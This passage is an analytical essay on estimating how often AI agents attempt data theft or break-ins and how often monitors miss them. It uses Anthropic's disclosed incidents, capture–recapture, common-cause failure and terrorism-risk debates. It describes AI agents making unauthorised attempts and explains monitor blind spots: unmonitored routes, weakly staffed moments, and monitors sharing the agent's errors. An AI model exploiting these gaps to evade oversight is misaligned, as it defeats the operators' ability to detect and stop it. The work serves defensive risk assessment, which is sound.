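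The count of break-ins during Anthropic's tests rose because somebody looked for more. The fourth incident the company disclosed was the earliest to occur, in January 2026.

The July scan missed that fourth incident because its coverage was incomplete, so a better catch rate on the transcripts it did examine would not have helped. The scan looked at about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access. In a follow-up letter about the incidents, the office of Rep. Casar, of the US House of Representatives, asked what those runs covered and whether Anthropic could affirm that the three known incidents were the only ones. According to Anthropic, the scan had missed a whole set of transcripts in which Claude also turned out to have had internet access. Staff noticed these in August while gathering files for METR, scanned them, and found the January incident.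 Anthropic searched the 481 million transcripts only after that.

An operator can check whether attempts are really increasing by running the same monitor over both years' logs and sorting the results by when each attempt happened. This only works if the logs still exist. A retrospective review of what OpenAI described as billions of test and training runs uncovered the Medicare breach almost two months after it happened. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days could not have found the breach that way.

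### Planting test cases

Re-scanning makes two years comparable, but it doesn't show how many attempts the monitor missed in each. One way to estimate this is to plant a known number of cases and count how many the monitor catches.

Suppose the insurer's security team adds 40 staged thefts to last year's logs without telling the reviewers. The monitoring and the reviewers together find 24 of them, or 60%. They also find six real attempts. If they are as good at finding real attempts as staged ones, the six are 60% of the total:

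estimated attempts = 6 / 0.6 = 10

About four real attempts therefore went unnoticed, but this estimate is rough. With only 40 staged cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 75%, which puts the total number of real attempts between 8 and 14. Chance variation in how many real attempts the reviewers found widens that range further.

The method is also useful when the reviewers find no real attempts. By the rule of three, finding none is consistent with an expected number of up to three *findable* attempts. If reviewers find 60% of attempts, the expected total could be as high as 3 / 0.6 = 5. Simply dividing zero by 0.6 would give an estimate of zero, which is too optimistic.

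The estimate covers only the stages that the staged cases pass through. If the team hands the cases directly to the monitor, the test doesn't measure coverage. If the team counts only the monitor's flags, the test leaves out the filter and the reviewers. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* criticizes Anthropic for publishing how often its monitors flag staged attacks but not how often those attacks reach a human. If the first stage flagged 90% of staged attacks and the filter kept 40% of those, the published figure would be 90%, but only 36% of the attacks would reach a reviewer. GovAI asks companies to report the share of activity they monitor, the share of staged attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between attack and detection. An outsider could use these four numbers to calculate most of the product at the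 start of this section.

Reviewers who know that a test is under way may also read more carefully than usual, which makes the estimated share too high and the estimated number of attempts too low. The staged thefts also have to resemble real ones. If the security team stages only crude thefts because they are the easiest to invent, the reviewers may find 60% of them but only 10% of the real ones. The six real attempts they found would then imply a total of 60 rather than 10.

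Replaying real incidents avoids that problem, but there are few to replay. Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the three incidents it disclosed in July. The classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in some of its products would have stopped two of the three. Two out of three is statistically consistent with a catch rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. Its new offline monitors also caught two, but missed the one Anthropic finds most concerning.

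### Comparing two reviews

The other method, capture–recapture, uses the overlap between two reviews of the same logs and needs no staged cases. Biologists use it to count fish by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them, and checking how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

Suppose an automated scan of the provider's logs finds 30 attempts. A team of auditors, working separately, finds 20, and 12 of these are also on the scan's list. The scan therefore found 12 of the auditors' 20 attempts, or 60%. If it was equally good at finding the attempts that the auditors missed, its 30 are 60% of the total, which makes 50. In general, if the reviews find n₁ and n₂ attempts and m of them are the same,

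estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 30 × 20 / 12 = 50

The two lists together contain 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different attempts, so about 12 of the estimated 50 remain unseen. This estimate is uncertain because the overlap is small. If the overlap had been 9 by chance, the estimated total would have been 67, and with an overlap of 15 it would have been 40.

The weak point is the assumption that the scan did as well on attempts the auditors missed as on those they found. Both reviews will tend to find the attempts that are easiest to notice. Suppose there are 200 attempts, 100 of them obvious and 100 subtle, and each review independently finds 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each review then finds 100 attempts, and the overlap is 81 + 1 = 82. The formula gives 100 × 100 / 82, or about 122. Since the two lists contain 118 different attempts, the provider would conclude that it had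 missed about four, when it had actually missed 82.

This weakness applies to a test that OpenAI has published. GovAI reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. In the formula, m then equals the number that employees found, so the estimated total equals the number that the monitor found, which implies that the monitor missed nothing. But as GovAI points out, the result means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

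The estimate can also be far too high if the scan and the auditors divide the logs between them, because they will then have few cases in common. False alarms also raise the estimate, because two reviews seldom flag the same innocent session. If each list in the first example also contained five innocent sessions that were not on the other list, the formula would give 35 × 25 / 12, or 73 attempts instead of 50. The two reviews must also use the same definition of an attempt and cover the same period. The estimate never includes attempts that neither review could have found, such as those in unlogged activity.

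Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents and no new ones as severe, so the formula gives an estimate of 4 × 4 / 4 = 4 incidents in total, with none unseen. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a search with only a 50% chance of finding each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time. The search also wasn't independent of the earlier findings, since Anthropic already knew about all four when it decided how to look for more.

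## Causes shared by several stages

Two reviews of the same logs may both overlook the subtle attempts, so an estimate of the chance that both miss an attempt will be too low if it treats the reviews as independent. Stages can depend on each other in the same way. The chain rule still holds when they do, but it multiplies conditional probabilities, and the error comes from using an average in place of one.

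Say the insurer is about to switch to a new model that is equally likely to be weak or strong. A strong model tries more often, succeeds more often and is harder to catch:

| | Weak | Strong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt in the year | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.105 |
| Chance that the attempt would succeed | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Chance that nobody stops it in time | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
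| Product of the three | 0.00002 | 0.06 | |

Multiplying the three averages gives 0.105 × 0.26 × 0.35, or about 0.0096. The true risk is the average of the two products, about 0.030, which is roughly three times as high.

To see where the difference comes from, imagine 100,000 such insurers, half with each model:

| | Weak | Strong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
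| Attempts | 500 | 10,000 | 10,500 |
| Attempts that would succeed | 10 | 5,000 | 5,010 |
| Of these, not stopped in time | 1 | 3,000 | 3,001 |

The chance of success given an attempt is 5,010 / 10,500, or about 0.48, because the strong model makes 95% of the attempts. The chance that nobody stops an attempt that would succeed is 3,001 / 5,010, or about 0.60, because the strong model makes nearly all such attempts. With these values, the chain rule gives 0.105 × 0.48 × 0.60, which is again 0.030.

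The total could be wrong even if every team did its own work correctly. One team might tell both models to steal dummy records and report an average success rate of 0.26. Another might simulate thefts by both models and report an average miss rate of 0.35. Each average gives the weak model half the weight, although it accounts for fewer than one in twenty attempts. It is safer to multiply the stage probabilities separately for each model and then average the results.

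Multiplying the averages can also overstate the risk. Suppose the attempt rates are swapped, so that the weak model tries with probability 0.20 and the strong one with probability 0.01, perhaps because its developer trained it more carefully. (A strong agent might also try rarely because it is waiting for a good moment, but then it would be more likely to succeed when it did try.) The weak model now contributes 20 incidents and the strong one 150, so the true risk is 0.0017. The product of the averages is still 0.0096, almost six times too high. The same three averages are therefore consistent with two risks that differ by a factor of nearly 18.

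### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Reliability engineers encountered this problem in backup equipment. If one pump in 100 fails when needed, two pumps should both fail only once in 10,000 times, unless a single cause disables both. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, split such a cause into two parts. The *root cause* is what goes wrong, and the *coupling factor* is what exposes several components to it. If a bad setting disables both of the insurer's monitors, the root cause is the bad setting and the coupling factor is the configuration file that both monitors read. Giving each monitor its own file would make it less likely that both fail together, even if staff kept making mistakes.

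When engineers know a shared cause, they can add it to the fault tree as a separate event, such as "a technician miscalibrates both sensors". For causes they can't list, they often use the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. The factor β is the share of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. The model assumes that a shared cause disables all the components at once.

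If two monitors each miss a proportion p of attempts, the chance that both miss an attempt is approximately

P(both miss) ≈ [(1 − β)p]² + βp

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the probability that both monitors miss an attempt is 0.0081 + 0.01, or 1.8%, compared with 1% if they were independent. A third monitor with the same failure rate lowers this only to 1.07%, and adding more monitors cannot bring it below βp, which is 1%. Ten independent monitors would all miss the same attempt only once in ten billion attempts.

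IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, includes a checklist of 37 questions for choosing β. The checklist gives values from 0.5% to 5% for the units that process signals, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for the valves or switches that carry out the response. An older checklist, by Humphreys, gives values from about 0.1% to 30%. Rausand and Lundteigen note criticism that the scores in the IEC checklist seem arbitrary. They also list common coupling factors, including the same design, the same software and the same procedures. Two AI monitors that run on the same model could share all three, so the industrial values may be much too low for them.

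Two components can be dependent even when no single fault disables both. Suppose two sensors each fail at a rate of 2% a year, and failures go unnoticed until an annual test. Each sensor's chance of being dead rises from close to zero just after one test to 2% just before the next, with an average of 1%. Because this chance rises and falls for both sensors at the same time, the average chance that both are dead is found by squaring the chance at each moment and then averaging over the year. The result is 0.02² / 3, or 1.33 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 from squaring the average. It matches the first term in Rausand and Lundteigen's formula when β is zero. Time since the last test affects both sensors, just as model strength affects the insurer's three stages.

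The nuclear industry now mostly uses more detailed models. The alpha-factor model, for example, estimates how often a failure disables exactly two components, exactly three, and so on. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 1.1% of failure events in one group of motor-driven pumps disable exactly two pumps. Among failures with an environmental cause, such as heat or debris, the share is about 3.5%. These estimates depend on a database of real events, which contains 164 common-cause events from 1997–2001 but only 13 from 2017–2020. Ma and colleagues expect this decline to make future estimates harder, and operators of AI agents have far less experience to draw on.

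### Bounds when nobody knows the dependence

An analyst who has only the separate probabilities can still say how large or small the combined one could be. Two events can't happen together more often than the rarer of them happens. If their probabilities add up to more than 1, they must overlap by at least the excess. These are the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) covers the case of one AI model checking another. If the two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, they make the same mistake 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent, but could do so up to 5% of the time when they are not.

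The probability that three events all occur is at most the smallest of their three probabilities and at least their sum minus 2, or zero if that is negative. With averages of 0.105, 0.26 and 0.35, the risk can therefore be anywhere from zero to 10.5%. Both versions of the weak-or-strong example lie in this range.

Measuring one conditional probability narrows the range of possible risk considerably. If the insurer learns that the chance of success given an attempt is 48%, the chance of an attempt that would succeed is about 5%, and the risk can't be higher than that.

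The upper bound can also help in a safety case. If the insurer could show that the chance of any attempt in a year is below 2%, the risk would be below its 2% limit regardless of how the stages are related. Multiplying three moderate probabilities to get under the limit would require evidence about their dependence.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. A computer would run all the versions and take the majority answer. The predicted benefits of this method, called *N-version programming*, depended on the versions failing independently.

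In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already passed several million tests.

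Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 126 if the failures had been independent. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Versions written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. One version from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together. This pair reached the Fréchet upper bound, so the Irvine version would have been useless as a check on the Virginia one.

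About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, each program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot to check for 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a poor understanding of geometry, and found no ambiguity in the specification that could explain the shared faults.

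Knight and Leveson's result comes from one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and they did not conclude that N-version programming never works. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what it had shown. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), later work by Hatton found that several versions can still be worth having even when they do not fail independently. The dispute is about the very large benefit that comes from multiplying small failure rates.

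Testing can't easily show that monitors fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. If the insurer has two monitors that each miss one attempt in 1,000, independence implies that both miss the same attempt one time in a million. By the rule of three, confirming this directly would take about three million staged attempts without a joint miss. The insurer would then have measured the joint rate and would no longer need to assume independence.

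### Why separate work isn't enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. Some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ be the share of all the versions that programmers might write that would fail on a particular input. Two versions chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

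P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the versions failed independently, only the first term would remain. That requires the variance to be zero, which happens only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee point out that assuming independence in effect replaces each input's difficulty with the average.

They illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, instead of the 0.25 expected if they were independent. The probability is higher because both coins face the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

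That difference is small, but it grows when the hard cases are rare and very hard. In another of their examples, the average version fails on two inputs in 10,000, and the goal is a majority vote that is wrong less than once in a billion inputs. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but it takes 17 with the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed. Adding versions can even make the vote more likely to be wrong. On an input where 60% of versions fail, a single version has a 60% chance of being wrong, while a majority of 21 versions has a chance of about 83%.

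For the insurer, the inputs are attempts and the versions are monitors. Suppose 90% of attempts are ordinary, and each of two monitors misses 2% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each monitor misses 82% of those. Each monitor then misses 10% of all attempts (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82). If the monitors' misses were independent overall, 1% of attempts would get past both. If they are independent only within each group, about 6.8% do (0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82²).

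A second monitor helps much more if the attempts it has trouble with differ from those that trouble the first. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, which extends Eckhardt and Lee's model, shows that using different development methods lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. In the insurer's case, suppose each monitor still has trouble with 10% of attempts, but never the same ones. Each monitor's miss rate stays at 10%, while the chance that both miss an attempt falls to about 0.36%, below the 1% that independence would give. An operator choosing a second monitor should therefore look at which attempts it misses, since its overall catch rate is the same whether the chance that both miss is 6.8% or 0.36%.

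### A monitor built like the agent it watches

Many operators use a language model to monitor an agent that is also a language model. If the agent and the monitor are the same model, the condition that leads the agent to make an attempt may also lead the monitor to miss it.

If one session in 10,000 contains an instruction that a model could misread as permission to send the customer table outside the company, and the agent misreads it 20% of the time, then 2,000 sessions a year produce 2,000 × 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.04 attempts, the number the insurer expects from its agent. A monitor running on the same model also misreads such instructions 20% of the time. It makes this mistake in only 0.002% of all sessions, but every attempt of this kind happens in a session with a misleading instruction. The monitor therefore misses 20% of these attempts even if its misreadings are independent of the agent's,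 and all of them if the two always misread the same instructions.

Staged thefts might not reveal the problem, because they are usually plain thefts, but real attempts of this kind happen only when the agent has misjudged the situation.

Using a different model for the monitor should help, but perhaps less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more correlated errors. A model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

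*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found something similar in multiple-choice questions about law. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The vote may also have done poorly because weaker models counted as much as the best one, so the 87% is clearer evidence of shared error. However, models may agree on wrong answers more often in an exam, where a wrong option can be attractive, than in the open-ended judgements that a monitor makes.

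Gorbett and colleagues studied a task closer to monitoring. They had 15 models judge whether claims were true, and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. For error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the errors, the rate of shared errors is

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

The second term is the amount that correlation adds. The researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity and found a correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Shared errors differed little, occurring on 9.8% of false claims for same-family pairs and 8.9% for mixed pairs. When the researchers read the same activity another way, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. A less correlated partner may have a higher error rate, which can cancel the gain from lower correlation.

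If two monitors each miss 10% of attempts, the formula implies that in the insurer's case both could miss 4.2% at a correlation of 0.36, or 3.3% at 0.26. Switching to a monitor from another model family therefore helps, but if the errors were independent, both would miss only 1%. Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's work than in their experiment, where both models judged the same fixed claims.

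They also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The testers show both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. An insurer could do the same with opposite claims about whether an agent had permission. The rate of such contradictions is only a minimum for the rate of shared errors, because the test can't distinguish two models that accept the false claim and reject the true one from two models that are right.

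### One blind spot and ten attempts

A shared cause can also link one attempt to the next. Suppose the insurer's monitoring covers 80% of the routes by which records could leave and flags half of the attempts on those routes. Each attempt then has a 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 chance of raising a flag. If an agent makes ten attempts and each is independent, the chance of at least one flag is

1 − 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 99.4%

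That calculation draws a new route for every attempt. If the agent uses the same route all ten times, monitoring either covers all ten attempts or none of them. Only the catch rate gets ten separate chances:

0.8 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 80%

The chance that all ten attempts go unnoticed has risen from 0.6% to 20%, and more attempts will not reduce it. If the catch rate also depends on something that is the same in every attempt, such as the file format, the ten attempts may be equivalent to a single attempt, with a 40% chance of being flagged.

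The formula for success before capture has the same weakness. In the earlier example, 10 of every 100 attempts would work if nobody intervened, but the security team stopped eight of those 10. The chance of success over an unlimited series of attempts was 6.25%.

Suppose the other two succeeded because a fifth of attempts use a route that nobody monitors. On the monitored routes, the team stops every attempt that would work. If the agent picks a route at random each time, the old result stands. If it picks once and keeps to that route, there is a 20% chance that it has picked the unmonitored one, where each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 and nobody ever catches it:

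| Number of attempts | New route each time | Same route every time |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2% | 2% |
| Up to five | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| No limit | 6.25% | 20% |

The two columns match for a single attempt, so a test with one attempt per run can't distinguish them. The response policy doesn't help on the unmonitored route either, because shutting everything down after the first catch has no effect if nothing is caught.

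### Bayesian networks and the case for simpler models

A Bayesian network represents dependence as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For each variable, the analyst fills in a table with its probability under every combination of its direct causes. The weak-or-strong example makes a small network:

```
model strength ─┬─> attempt
                ├─> unhindered success
                └─> no timely detection
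```

The three stages are independent once the model's strength is known. Seven numbers therefore describe the whole network: the chance that the model is strong and, for each stage, one probability if the model is strong and another if it is not.

The network also lets evidence about one stage change the estimates for the others. Suppose testers tell the new model to steal the dummy records once, and it succeeds. A strong model would succeed half the time and a weak one 2% of the time, so the probability that the model is strong rises from 50% to 96%. The estimated risk rises from 3.0% to 5.8%, because a model that is probably strong is also more likely to try and harder to catch. An analyst who treated the stages as independent would update only the success factor, from 0.26 to 0.48, and would raise the risk estimate from 0.96% to 1.8%. If the model fails to steal the records, the network's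 risk estimate falls from 3.0% to 2.0%.

Jackson and colleagues see this ability to combine evidence as one of the main advantages of Bayesian networks for AI risk. Another is that anyone who checks the model can see which causes it assumes. They also describe several limits. The tables grow quickly, and a variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities. The arrows can't form a loop, so a standard network can't show attackers and defenders reacting to each other. Experts also struggle to supply accurate numbers when there are few past cases.

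Perrier's *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) recommends *copulas*, functions that join separate probability distributions into one, for quantities such as costs and delays. The insurer could separately estimate the size of a leak and the delay before anyone notices it, then choose a copula in which longer delays tend to go with larger leaks. It would need evidence for the strength of that link, or it would have to guess.

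Most published models of AI risk leave all this out. Writing up a workshop of 22 experts in September 2026, Jackson and colleagues report that most current models simply assume that their parameters are independent, and that this is "rarely justified". Their example is that an AI system which is good at creating malware is probably also good at avoiding detection, which is the positive correlation that made the insurer's product of averages three times too low. (Estimates that rely on the same data can also be wrong together, even if the events themselves are unrelated.)

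The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of parameters. With n parameters there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five parameters have 10 possible correlations and ten parameters have 45. Each correlation needs its own evidence. Jackson and colleagues argue that adding these correlations can introduce so much new uncertainty that it defeats the purpose of including them, and they consider this a strong practical reason to use fewer parameters. Workshop participants also doubted that the available data could support very detailed models, which may look more accurate than they are.

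A smaller model makes it realistic to check every link, but it does not remove the dependence. A three-stage model filled with averages goes wrong just as the insurer's did. Another way to keep the model small is to represent only the most important shared cause. With one cause that has two states, such as weak and strong capability, ten parameters need 21 numbers, compared with 55 for ten probabilities and all their correlations. This works well if capability is the main link between the stages, but badly if the main link is something else, such as a route that nobody monitors.

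The insurer could also measure two stages together. If it stages thefts with the monitoring switched on and counts how many get the records out, the result includes any dependence between success and detection. In the weak-or-strong example, the combined figure would be 3,001 / 10,500, or about 29%, provided that each model's share of the staged thefts matches its share of real attempts. Multiplying by the 0.105 chance of an attempt gives 3.0%. The insurer would learn less about what to fix, however, and would have to repeat the whole test whenever the model or the monitoring changed.

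## When the decision to try depends on the odds

A pump cannot choose to fail while its backup is out for repair, so engineers can estimate how often parts fail separately from how well the plant copes. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes a system as failing when the load on it exceeds its capacity. Testers can measure a building's capacity by shaking a model of it, and the result has no effect on earthquakes, but thieves might respond to what they learn about a target's defenses. If the insurer improves its monitoring, would-be thieves may give up, pick another target or wait for a better moment, so a change in the probability of detection can also change the probability of an attempt.

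### A rule for deciding whether to try

In the simplest model, an attacker tries if the expected gain exceeds the expected cost of getting caught:

P(success) × gain > P(caught) × cost of getting caught

Suppose a disgruntled employee could sell the insurer's records for $300,000, getting caught would cost $200,000 in lost salary and legal trouble, and the theft works unless the security team stops it. If the team stops 50% of thefts, the expected gain is $150,000 and the expected cost is $100,000, so the employee tries. At 70%, the expected gain is $90,000 and the expected cost is $140,000, so the employee doesn't. The decision changes at 60%, where the expected gain equals the expected cost.

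Under this rule, the better monitoring deters this employee, so the chance of a theft falls from 50% to zero. An analyst who kept the attempt probability fixed would expect it to fall only to 30%.

Late detection can also deter people, although it counts as a miss in the product. If the team still stops only 50% of thefts, but audits later identify 60% of the thieves who got away, the total chance of getting caught is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80%. The expected cost is then $160,000, and the employee no longer tries. This works only if the audits identify the thief, and Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, point out that an organisation may discover that someone passed information to a competitor without ever finding out who. They also warn that security measures can make employees feel mistrusted and more inclined to evade the rules, which the simple rule leaves out.

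A thief deterred from one target may steal from another instead. Suppose the insurer's claims database also holds records worth $300,000, and the team stops 55% of thefts there. The 70% rate deters the employee from stealing the customer table, but he or she will try to steal the claims records instead, because the expected gain is $135,000 and the expected cost is $110,000. The insurer's chance of losing records to this employee therefore falls only from 50% to 45%, although an estimate that covered only the customer table would put it at zero.

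An attacker can also wait. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, consider one who acts only on a day when the chance of success is above some minimum. If the chance on any given day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, the results are:

| Minimum chance the attacker will accept | Average wait | Average chance of success |
|---|---|---|
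| 0% | 1 day | 50% |
| 50% | 2 days | 75% |
| 90% | 10 days | 95% |
| 99% | 100 days | 99.5% |

The defences are the same in every row of the table, but the chance of success given an attempt depends on the attacker's patience. A test on randomly chosen days would give a 50% success rate for every row. Even the most patient attacker has a 97% chance of finding a suitable day within a year.

### Choosing the weak moments

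Choice can do as much damage to an estimate of detection. Suppose that in 90% of opportunities the insurer would stop a theft with probability 0.95, and in the other 10%, perhaps when the night shift is short of staff, with probability 0.20. The average chance that nobody stops it is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.125

A thief who can tell the two kinds of moment apart will act only in the second, where the chance of not getting caught is 80%, or 6.4 times the average. Knowing the difference also affects whether the thief tries at all. An average 87.5% chance of getting caught strongly deters the disgruntled employee, but a 20% chance does not.

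Many thieves will be able to tell only roughly. If the employee judges each moment correctly some of the time and acts only when the monitoring looks weak, the chance of getting away with it is:

| Share of moments judged correctly | Chance that nobody stops the theft |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 12.5% |
| 80% | 28% |
| 90% | 42.5% |
| 99% | 74% |
| 100% | 80% |

Being right 80% of the time helps less than one might expect, because most moments are well guarded. Out of 1,000 moments, 80 of the 100 weakly guarded ones seem weakly guarded, but so do 180 of the 900 well-guarded ones. An employee who accounted for this would need to be right about 89% of the time before a theft was worth trying.

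An overconfident thief who thinks every moment is a weak one will act at the first opportunity, with the average chance of 12.5%. A thief who reliably mistakes strong moments for weak ones will have a chance of only 5%. The average is therefore a reasonable or even cautious estimate of the third factor for attackers who can't tell the moments apart or who misjudge them. The first factor still depends on what attackers believe, because the overconfident thief will try, while a realistic thief who is equally unable to tell the moments apart will not.

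Brown and Cox suggest that defenders can reduce the threat by revealing credible information about their countermeasures. Whether this helps the insurer depends on what it reveals. Announcing that it stops 87.5% of thefts might deter employees, but publishing the night shift's staffing would help them choose when to try.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts argued about this in the years after the attacks of September 2001. The US Department of Homeland Security was using methods based on the formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence", which has the same structure as Sandia's equation for guards and fences. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that the formula ignores correlations between its terms, that the resulting risks can't simply be added up, and that defenders can't tell from the scores how best to divide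 a budget for defence. Cox also objected to asking experts directly how likely an intelligent opponent is to act, instead of modelling how the opponent pursues its goals. Cox favoured a two-level model, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then picks the defence for which that response does the least harm.

The same year, the US National Research Council published a review of the department's 2006 bioterrorism assessment, which ranked 28 pathogens using an event tree with 17 stages. Some stages were choices by the terrorists, such as the target and the pathogen, and experts supplied a probability for each choice. The review committee objected that for decisions this complex, the probability of an attacker's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". For example, according to the review's third chapter, if scientists discovered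 that a pathogen was far more effective than they had thought, the model's estimate of the harm would change, but the probability that terrorists would choose that pathogen would not.

The committee advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the problems, and to explore models of intelligent adversaries in addition to event trees. An earlier interim report from the National Academies, the council's parent body, had suggested using red teams, groups of people who play the adversary. For the insurer, staging thefts at random moments would measure the 12.5% average, but a red team that knew what an employee knows and chose its own moment would get a result closer to 80%.

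Five members of the committee made the case more bluntly in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagined applying the department's method before September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as the target and planes as the weapon, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. The small product is weak evidence against the method, because any single detailed scenario should have a small probability and an event tree adds up a great many of them. The more serious problem is that the experts may spread the probability evenly over options that an attacker would not choose equally often. If they do this for ten targets, nine with a 0.05 chance of success and one with a 0.80 chance, the tree gives an average of 0.125, and an informed attacker again does 6.4 times better.

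Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the method in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that because the defender doesn't know what the attacker will choose, an event tree can represent the choice as uncertain, like any other unknown. Brown and Cox quote them as seeing "no fundamental difference" in this respect between terrorism and natural or engineered hazards.

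Brown and Cox answered with counterexamples. In one, an attacker reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks and always picks the third. The attacks ranked most likely then never happen, so publishing the ranking makes it wrong.

Another counterexample doesn't require the attacker to see the defender's analysis. An attack on city A has a 30% chance of success and one on city B a 60% chance, and a success kills a million people. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 in one city, or to 200,000 in both. An attacker who knows only these odds will choose B, so the defender should protect B. But the attacker may first be able to find out whether an attack would work. The example's numbers imply the following expected deaths:

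| Defence | Attacker can't find out | Can find out about B | Can find out about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Protect B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Protect both partly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

In the last column, the attacker picks A if both attacks would work. If the attacker can investigate B, they have a 40% chance of discovering that an attack there would fail and switching to A, which the defender has left unprotected. The defender then does better by partially protecting both cities.

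An event tree could handle this example by including a branch for what the attacker discovers, and Brown and Cox accept that an analyst can model an attacker's future information with decision trees or game trees. Their objection is to leaving it out. But in a letter of 2011, Ezell called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts can't take into account knowledge that only the attackers have. They pointed to another of their invented examples, in which elite and ordinary attackers have used two types of attack:

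| | Successes with type A | Successes with type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B works about twice as well as type A for both groups, and it looks safe in the last row only because the elite attackers have seldom used it. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen the defences against type A. If this pushes everyone towards type B and each group's success rate with type B stays the same, the overall success rate will rise from 29% to 49%, when the defender would have expected it to fall to 11%.

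Ezell objected that toy examples don't prove that the alternatives would work on a realistic scale. Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Both points are fair. A probability can legitimately express the defender's ignorance, so Ezell and colleagues can defend an event tree as a description of risk under the present defences. Their case is weaker when the defender uses the tree to choose new defences, because the attacker's choices may change in response.

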